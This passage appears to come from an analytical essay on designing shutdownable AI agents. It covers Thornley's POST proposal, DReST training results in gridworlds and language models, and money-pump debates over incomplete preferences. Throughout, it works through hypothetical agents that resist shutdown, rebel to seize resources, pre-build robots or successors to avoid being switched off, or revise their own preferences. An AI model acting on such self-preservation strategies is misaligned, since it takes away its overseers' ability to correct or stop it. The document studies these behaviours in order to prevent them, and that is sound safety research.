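POST can also produce a combination of choices that neither a flattening utility curve nor a convex risk function can. An agent with CARA utility (α = 0.02) at each length still leaves the switch alone, since 100 units are better than 60 on any rising curve. If its choice doesn't affect how long it runs, it also keeps its 40 units in the gamble case. But if failure means a shutdown that wipes out everything, this agent also tries to seize more, because its caution applies only to payoffs at a given length, not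 to the chance of a shorter run.

### Payments to an agent that doesn't fear shutdown

This is in tension with the proposal to pay risk-averse AIs to cooperate, which relies on their aversion to losing future payments. Thornley does not discuss the combination in his account of POST, so what follows is an inference from Neutrality+.

Suppose a POST agent with α = 0.01 is 51 per cent sure of being paid if it cooperates. If it rebels, it either wins enormous resources or fails and is shut down. If shutdown also ends its pay, both options are worth nothing at the short length. At the long length, cooperating is worth at most 0.51, while rebelling is worth almost 1 because the agent is still running only if the rebellion succeeded. The agent therefore rebels, however large the payment and however unlikely success is.

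Developers could instead promise to spend the money on the agent's goal even after shutting it down, as long as it had cooperated. If both lengths have equal weight, the agent treats rebellion as having a 50 per cent chance of success, and $394 is enough. But it demands this much even if the real chance is 1 per cent, when an ordinary CARA agent would accept about $2. Trainers who want long-term investment will probably give the short length less weight. If the agent acts as if early shutdown had a 10 per cent chance, no payment is enough unless the agent is more than 90 per cent sure of receiving it.

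Penalties that don't involve shutdown would work better. Thornley suggests that people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist shutdown. A POST agent has a reason to care about losing that support or trade, because the loss lowers its payoff for a given length of run.

### When avoiding shutdown is free or has side benefits

If disabling the switch used no resources, both options in the protection case would be worth 0 at the short length and 100 at the long one. The agent would have no preference between them, so it would sometimes disable the switch. In an earlier statement of the proposal, Thornley relies on people to ensure that preventing a shutdown always requires at least a small sacrifice.

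One way to keep such an agent from resisting shutdown is to train it to dislike resisting. Even a weak and inconsistent aversion would help, because it only has to break a tie between resisting and not resisting.

An agent might also block a shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only off switch because the site is convenient. It would not interfere with a switch located elsewhere, so several independent ways to shut it down should be enough.

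Survival can also be evidence about the agent's prospects, which is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip if the shutdown comes early and 3 if it doesn't. If it resists, it makes none if the shutdown comes early but expects to make 10 if it doesn't, because surviving after resisting would show that it is powerful. Neutrality does not determine which option the agent should choose. If the two lengths count equally, the totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so Neutrality+ favours resisting, even though it uses resources that could have made one paperclip.

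Thornley replies that surviving without resistance would also be good news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. The agent would therefore prefer the feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of avoiding the early shutdown from 10 per cent to only 10.01 per cent. These replies give reasons to think effective resistance is less likely, but they depend on what the agent believes, so they are weaker than the guarantee for ordinary cases.

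### Copies, successors and robots built in advance

A POST agent may build other agents because they help with its work. If it copies itself, the copies will also satisfy POST. Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't satisfy POST would be harder to make. The POST agent would probably have to train it and would face the problem of giving it the right goals. Developers could also watch for attempts to do this more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

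An agent can still use copies and successors to continue its project after it is shut down. Suppose the agent in the protection case can spend 10 of its 100 units on a successor that will produce 60 units if people shut down the original, and nothing otherwise. Building the successor is worth 60 + 90 = 150 and not building it is worth 0 + 100 = 100, so the agent builds it. This follows from Neutrality+ for any agent that values what happens after its own shutdown, though Thornley does not work through such a case. Designers could try to define shutdown as stopping the agent and all its successors, but they would then need a way to send the signal to all of them.

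The agent may also arrange in advance for a machine to protect it from shutdown. In an example that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent faces a coin toss. If the toss is bad, the agent will run for a long time and end with $2. If the toss is good, the agent will end with $5 if it runs for a long time, but people will probably shut it down early, leaving it with $2. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the shutdown if the toss is good.

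| Outcome | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad toss, long run, $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Good toss, early shutdown, $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Good toss, long run, $5 | 10% | 40% |
| Average over long runs | $2.50 | $3.33 |

The robot doesn't change the value of an early shutdown, but it raises the average value of a long run because a larger share of long runs then follow a good toss. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. If both lengths count equally, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for it, so Neutrality+ permits some spending to avoid shutdown when the agent can commit before it learns its prospects. Once it has seen the toss, it would no longer pay to resist shutdown. This reversal violates the full independence axiom, so someone might be able to exploit the agent, or the agent might change its own preferences.

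Thornley does not expect this to be a serious problem. The agent wouldn't build the robot if it cost $1, and people can try to make such commitments expensive. The agent would also choose the cheapest method, even if it was obvious to everyone. In a further example, building the robot secretly costs $1, while building it openly costs 50 cents but leads to a 99 per cent chance of immediate shutdown. The agent builds it openly, because the higher chance of shutdown doesn't matter to it.

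A POST agent does protect itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so two trajectories can have the same length even if the agent is disabled halfway through one of them. He describes a litter-collecting robot that will receive the signal after four steps. Crossing a busy road at once gives it an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0, for an expected utility of 2. Waiting one step for the road to clear gives it 3 for certain, so it waits.

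The definition of the shutdown signal therefore matters a great deal. If people cut the agent's power without sending the signal, they have disabled it but not shut it down in the relevant sense, so it has the usual reasons to stop them. It also has a reason to resist people who try to confiscate its resources and leave it running.

### Training agents to vary how long they run

Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than full alignment with human preferences, because it is a simple condition that doesn't depend on what people want. Under his behavioural definition, trainers only need to make the agent choose at random between lengths and competently among trajectories of the same length. An ordinary reward function doesn't make the agent choose at random, because when an agent can always tell what state it is in, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy.

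DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) solves this problem by lowering the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between a short and a long run ten times. Each time, it earns 1 point for doing as well as possible at the length it chose, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of that length. Always choosing the long run earns about 6.5 points, while choosing each length with probability 1/2 earns about 8.0 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but an agent that can't remember its earlier runs can't alternate, so it does best by choosing each length with equal probability.

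Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. The agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. The study introduced two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

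where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects at each length, as a share of the most it could expect to collect at that length, averaged using the agent's own probabilities of choosing each length. The agents learned to score well on both.

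*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the behaviour carries over to gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.74 on usefulness with either algorithm. This was 11 per cent higher than the score of conventionally trained agents with PPO, and 18 per cent higher with A2C. The DReST agents' neutrality scores were 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. In a gridworld with two possible run lengths, an agent with a neutrality score of 0.75 chooses one of them about 78 per cent of the time.

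*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports results for fine-tuned language models. In one write-up of the paper, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both score 1.00 for usefulness and neutrality on tasks held out from training. Another write-up covers four models, with usefulness between 0.990 and 0.998 and neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88.

The most relevant test put the language models in a new kind of situation, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. In the experiment with two models, DReST training roughly halved the probability that they did so. In the experiment with four models, it lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown in every model, compared with both the untrained model and one fine-tuned on a conventional reward. This is encouraging, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never give something up to influence shutdown when it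 gained nothing else. The models learned to vary the length of their runs much more thoroughly than they learned to stop giving things up to change it.

### The loss of performance

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness hides a large loss. In his example, a gridworld run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it by three. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long run. A conventionally trained agent learns to press the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each does as well as possible at whatever length it chooses.

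The loss has no upper limit. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize the problem and accept that the expected number of coins better measures usefulness in the ordinary sense. He compares a neutral agent to a tax-dodger who ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail.

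Thornley's account contains an answer to this comparison. The tax-dodger's reasoning fails because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But Thorstad's main complaint is that the agent serves its users badly, which it could do even with consistent preferences.

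A better reply is that agents in the real world will choose between same-length lotteries rather than between certain lengths, and Neutrality+ lets them invest for the long term and protect themselves from accidents. Suppose that in the example with 100 coins, pressing the button only raised the chance of a long run from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent would have no preference and would still choose at random if pressing it took no effort, but would never press it if the slight detour lost it a coin. The agent therefore does lose some performance, but only in situations where it could do more good by influencing when it receives the shutdown signal.

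Designers can reduce the loss by deciding which events count as shutdown. A user who wants an agent to renew its own server contract can treat an expired contract as an accident, which the agent will pay to avoid. Treating the off switch the same way would remove the protection that POST provides. Thorstad doubts that this protection is worth a large loss of performance, because he thinks existing arguments have not shown that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. Thornley's case for accepting the loss is strongest for agents whose goals their developers can't check.

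## Whether departures from expected utility last

An AI that starts out with incomplete preferences or an unusual attitude to risk may not keep them. Omohundro expects that a machine able to rewrite itself will remove weaknesses that others could exploit, until it behaves like an expected utility maximizer. The standard arguments for instrumental convergence would then apply to it, whatever preferences its developers had trained it to have.

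### A money pump against preference gaps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knows all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

His simplest pump against incomplete preferences needs only three options. Take a paperclip-making agent that satisfies POST, so it has no preference between runs of different lengths:

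- A: a short run with 50 paperclips
- A−: a short run with 49 paperclips
- B: a long run with 50 paperclips

The agent prefers A to A−, which is A with one fewer paperclip, and has no preference between B and either one. It starts with A. Someone offers to exchange A for B, and then B for A−. The agent's preferences permit both exchanges, but if it makes both, it loses a paperclip. If it decides on each exchange by flipping a fair coin, it ends with A− a quarter of the time.

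A careful agent would refuse the first exchange, because accepting might leave it with something worse than A and can't lead to anything it prefers to A. Gustafsson defends this kind of precaution and then describes a second pump that exploits it. The agent goes through up to four steps. At each of the first three, it can take the offer or go on:

| Step | Offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short run, 49 paperclips |
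| 2 | Short run, 48 paperclips |
| 3 | Long run, 50 paperclips |
| 4 | Either a short run with 50 paperclips or a long run with 49 |

At step 4, the agent has no preference, so it might choose the long run with 49. Going on from step 3 could therefore lose it a paperclip and could not lead to anything it prefers to the long run with 50, so it would stop at step 3 and take that run. At step 2, it would then be choosing between a short run with 48 and a long run with 50. It has no preference between these either, so it might take the 48. To avoid that risk, it takes the short run with 49 at step 1. It could have had a short run with 50 by going on each time and choosing the short run at the end.

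Gustafsson argues that preferences that would force a loss in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. He does not claim that anyone is likely to run such a scheme. His argument is not by itself a prediction about AI, since an agent that never expects to meet these offers has little reason to rewrite itself because of them.

### A policy that blocks the pump

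Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent will choose dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility, though some writers on AI safety have claimed otherwise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify the preferences that an expected utility maximizer has, but do not imply that agents without those preferences will choose dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences. Thornley also argues that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness.

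That leaves Gustafsson's money pumps, which assume that an agent's choice at each step depends only on the options it can still reach. Thornley proposes a policy that violates this assumption, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down.

In the four-step example, an agent that has turned down the long run with 50 paperclips won't choose the long run with 49 at step 4, so it takes the short run with 50. At step 2, it has already turned down a short run with 49, so it won't accept one with 48. If it continues past step 1, it therefore ends up with 50 paperclips, in either a long or a short run. By the agent's standards, neither outcome is worse than a short run with 49, and the short run with 50 is better, so it continues and loses nothing.

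Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows the offers in advance and looks ahead. Suppose the agent turned down W, and the policy now rules out X because X is worse than W, leaving only Y. If the agent preferred X to Y, then by transitivity Y would also be worse than W. Every option the agent could still reach would be worse than W, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken W.

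An agent that always takes B over A− after turning down A has not necessarily acquired, in effect, a preference for B. If it had never had the chance to take A, it would still choose between B and A− at random.

Gustafsson objects that options the agent can no longer reach are sunk costs, and that letting them influence a choice is irrational. In his account of POST, Thornley replies that this hardly matters for AI, because developers need an agent that can make a plan and keep to it, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

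### Gaps as a committee with vetoes

An agent might also respond to a preference gap by keeping what it has. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. He models this person as a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, each of whom can veto any change. If the number of options is finite, a large enough committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Such a committee would refuse the first exchange in the three-option pump.

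Wentworth later argued against this picture in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They contend that the committee's members would strike bargains that close the gaps in its preferences. Suppose one member cares only about the payoff in a short run and the other only about the payoff in a long run. Two offers are equally likely. The first takes 1 unit from the short run and adds 5 to the long run, and the second does the reverse. Vetoes would block both. But if the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer arrives, each expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 units. A committee that has made every such bargain acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so its preferences have no gaps.

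Closing gaps in this way is dangerous when it involves trades over the length of the run, but not in every case. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ also adds up utilities across run lengths, yet it does not disable the off switch when doing so uses resources.

For example, suppose one member benefits only from a long run and the other only from a short run. There are two equally likely situations. In the first, a long run is worth 100 units to the first member and a short run is worth 10 to the second. In the second, a long run is worth 10 and a short run 100. If the agent does nothing, the chance of an early shutdown is 0.5, so each member expects 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 27.5 units. If they agree to prevent shutdown in the first situation and cause it in the second, each expects 0.5 × 100 = 50.

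An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would also favour this bargain if it could commit itself before learning which situation it was in. Runs of each length would then be worth 100 on average instead of 55. Once it knew the situation, it would not give up anything to carry out the bargain. The same weakness could lead a POST agent to protect itself from shutdown by building a robot in advance, so the committee argument is most worrying for agents that can commit themselves early.

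### Choosing among plans

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences. Under a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, excluding any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. The agent then never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have planned for.

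The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. When chance events are involved, the proof for naive agents, but not the one for sophisticated agents, assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen assumes precise probabilities, so the proofs do not cover agents whose preferences have gaps because they have a range of probabilities.

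A further worry is trammelling, in which an agent's earlier choices gradually fix its later ones until it behaves as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent chooses B over A, and later has an unexpected choice between B and A−, which is worse than A. Having turned down A, it won't take A−, so it must choose B despite its gap between B and A−.

Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur when an agent knows in advance what choices it may face. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick one at random and then walk predictably towards it, but it was free to pick either at the start. When new options appear unexpectedly, limited trammelling can occur. If preferences and comparability are both transitive and there are no chance events, the agent can always choose among the best options of each comparable group. For a POST agent, each run length is one such group, so the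 agent can still choose at random between the best short run and the best long run.

In response to Petersen, Wentworth objected that this puts all the trammelling at the beginning. An agent that has settled on a plan will act from then on as if it had complete preferences. If the plan involves leaving the shutdown button unpressed, the agent might stop its operators from pressing it, even though it could have chosen a different plan at the start.

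Thornley's policy can have this effect. Suppose an agent turns down a short run with 50 paperclips in favour of a long run with 50. Its operators then unexpectedly decide to shut it down early, which would leave it with 30, but it can resist and complete the long run with 49. POST alone would make it choose between these at random. But a short run with 30 is worse than the short run it turned down, so the policy makes it resist.

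This example depends on the agent being able to choose the length of its run with certainty. Thornley expects that in deployment, every option will leave some chance of every length. Neutrality+ then ranks all the options, apart from exact ties. As Thornley notes, this makes a POST agent's preferences complete in deployment, so it needs no policy for handling gaps. It allows the shutdown, because resisting would only lower the payoff it gets from a long run. The pump against incompleteness is therefore a smaller threat to POST than the example suggests. But a POST agent still violates independence, and other pumps exploit that.

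### Pumps against rank-dependent and maxmin agents

As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom all assume completeness. But Gustafsson's money pumps against Allais and Ellsberg preferences don't assume it, so defending incomplete preferences does not protect rank-dependent or maxmin agents from them.

For Ellsberg's urn, the pump combines the bets with a coin toss. Suppose a winning bet pays 100 units, and an agent has a ticket that becomes a bet on red or yellow if a fair coin lands heads and a bet on blue if it lands tails. Whatever the urn contains, the ticket wins half the time, because each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin.

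After the toss, someone offers the agent a different bet for 10 units:

| Coin | Agent's bet | Worst-case value | Bet on offer | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red or yellow | 33 | Blue or yellow | 67 |
| Tails | Blue | 0 | Red | 33 |

A maxmin agent accepts either way. Each colour still wins on exactly one side of the coin, so the agent has given up 10 units for the same even chance of winning. A sophisticated agent foresees this and would give up 9 units beforehand to have the later offers withdrawn, even though it could have kept its ticket for nothing.

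Gustafsson's money pump against violations of independence works in a similar way. An example is the sophisticated rank-dependent agent that would give up half a unit to have its sure option removed.

A maxmin agent no longer reverses its plans if its set of probabilities is made rectangular. Before the toss, it already values the original ticket at 17 units and the ticket with exchanges at 50. But it still gives up 10 units for a chance of winning that it already had.

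A resolute agent can escape by planning to refuse both exchanges and keeping to the plan. This demands more than Thornley's policy, which only settles choices between options the agent doesn't rank. The resolute maxmin agent must refuse an exchange that would improve its worst case by 33 units, even though it now prefers to accept.

Gustafsson considers several ways to make sense of this and rejects them all. If the agent acts against its present preferences, it no longer serves its own ends. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that exposed it to the money pump. The second reply matters more for predicting AI, because an agent that revises its preferences to avoid losses does what Omohundro expects. But an agent can be resolute without changing its preferences if developers train it to keep to its plans.

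Resoluteness would still weaken a rank-dependent agent's caution, as Thoma argues. A resolute maxmin agent may keep more of its caution, because planning ahead does not supply the missing probabilities.

Gustafsson accepts that his case for continuity is weaker. An agent that violates this axiom may give up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances, which comes close to giving something up for nothing. This applies to the agent that Benavoli and colleagues propose, which puts obeying shutdown instructions above everything else. But an agent with absolute priorities might not count the sacrifice as a loss, so it has less reason to change.

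### Repeated gambles and many copies

An agent that no one can exploit may still find reasons to take more risks. Forethought describes two related arguments, citing work by Thoma, Orri Stefánsson, Hayden Wilkinson and others. First, a risk-averse agent that faces the same choice often enough may prefer taking the risk every time to playing safe every time. Second, if many copies of an agent face the choice separately, each copy may prefer that they all take the risk. They could agree to do so, or each could take it assuming that the others will reason the same way.

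Consider an agent whose utility is the square root of its resources. In the gamble case, it keeps its 40 units, because √40 = 6.3 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. Now suppose three copies face independent versions of the case and each cares about the total. If they all keep what they have, the total is 120 units, with a utility of 10.95. If they all try to seize more, the expected utility is

0.375 × √100 + 0.375 × √200 + 0.125 × √300 = 11.22

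so all three prefer to try. The rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² needed eight copies. If each copy cares only about its own resources, neither agent has any reason to change.

This effect does not occur for agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Their expected shortfall from maximum utility is E[e^(−αw)]. For n identical, independent gambles whose results add up, the shortfall is that of a single gamble raised to the power n. With α = 0.02, the shortfall for a single gamble is 0.45 for keeping the 40 units and 0.57 for trying to seize more. Since 0.45ⁿ is less than 0.57ⁿ for every n, the copies keep their resources however many there are.

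By the same calculation, any number of CARA copies would disable the switch in the protection case, which developers would not want, because the shortfall is 0.30 for disabling it and 0.44 for leaving it alone. But three or more copies of the square-root agent would leave the switch alone if their shutdowns were independent.

Repetition need not change a maxmin agent's choice either. If the unknown chance of success is the same for every copy, n attempts to seize more have a worst-case value of 30n, which is less than the 40n the copies already have. But the agent may lose its caution by learning from the results of earlier attempts.

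Forethought concludes that CARA preferences are stable under reflection. They satisfy all four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work against them, and repetition doesn't undermine them. A real AI could only approximate a CARA function, so it might be exploitable, but Thornley and MacAskill argue that changing its preferences would not fix this, because it would have to approximate any other preferences too. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals also supports the conclusion, since an AI that judges a change to its preferences by its existing ones will usually have a reason to keep them.

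However, an AI's caution about money could change even if its ultimate goals did not. Suppose it has a CARA utility function over paperclips and α = 0.01 per dollar at today's prices. If paperclips became 100 times more expensive, α would fall to 0.0001 per dollar. In Forethought's main example, the payment needed to prevent a rebellion would rise from about $393 to about $39,300. If paperclips became 100 times cheaper, α would rise to 1 per dollar, and the AI would be cautious enough to prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a likely but less certain payment, however large. Developers who relied on a particular degree of caution would need to monitor what the AI thinks money can buy.

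### Evidence from language models

Research on language models gives some evidence that their preferences become more consistent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer. More capable models chose more decisively and had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better. The value they placed on a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

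This is evidence that models can come to resemble expected utility maximizers without anyone exploiting them. It is weaker evidence that they have no preference gaps, because the models had to choose one of two options. A model with a gap and a model that was exactly indifferent could both choose each option half the time.

The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used can also hide preference gaps. It gives each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation. Suppose a language model reliably prefers A to A−, but chooses about evenly between B and either of them. A preference gap would produce this pattern, but the statistical model can also fit it by giving B a large random variation. A better test would take two options the language model chooses between evenly, improve one just enough that the language model reliably prefers it to the original, and check whether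 the choice is still even.

Forced choices may also hide a reluctance to choose at all, which Claude Opus 5.5 often showed in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests. However, OpenAI's newer models were closer to risk-neutral than its older ones in those tests, which is some evidence of a trend towards maximizing expected payoffs.

Training may be a more immediate threat to unusual preferences than an AI's own reflection. Ordinary rewards give an agent no reason to choose at random, so training on them can produce complete preferences in Thornley's behavioural sense. Later training on ordinary tasks could therefore undo the effects of DReST, even if the agent never faces a money pump.

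Attitudes to risk may be just as easy to change. Forethought cites an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in which a single pass through 32 training examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. If so few examples can make a model cautious, a similar number might reverse the change, so developers would need to repeat their tests after each round of training.
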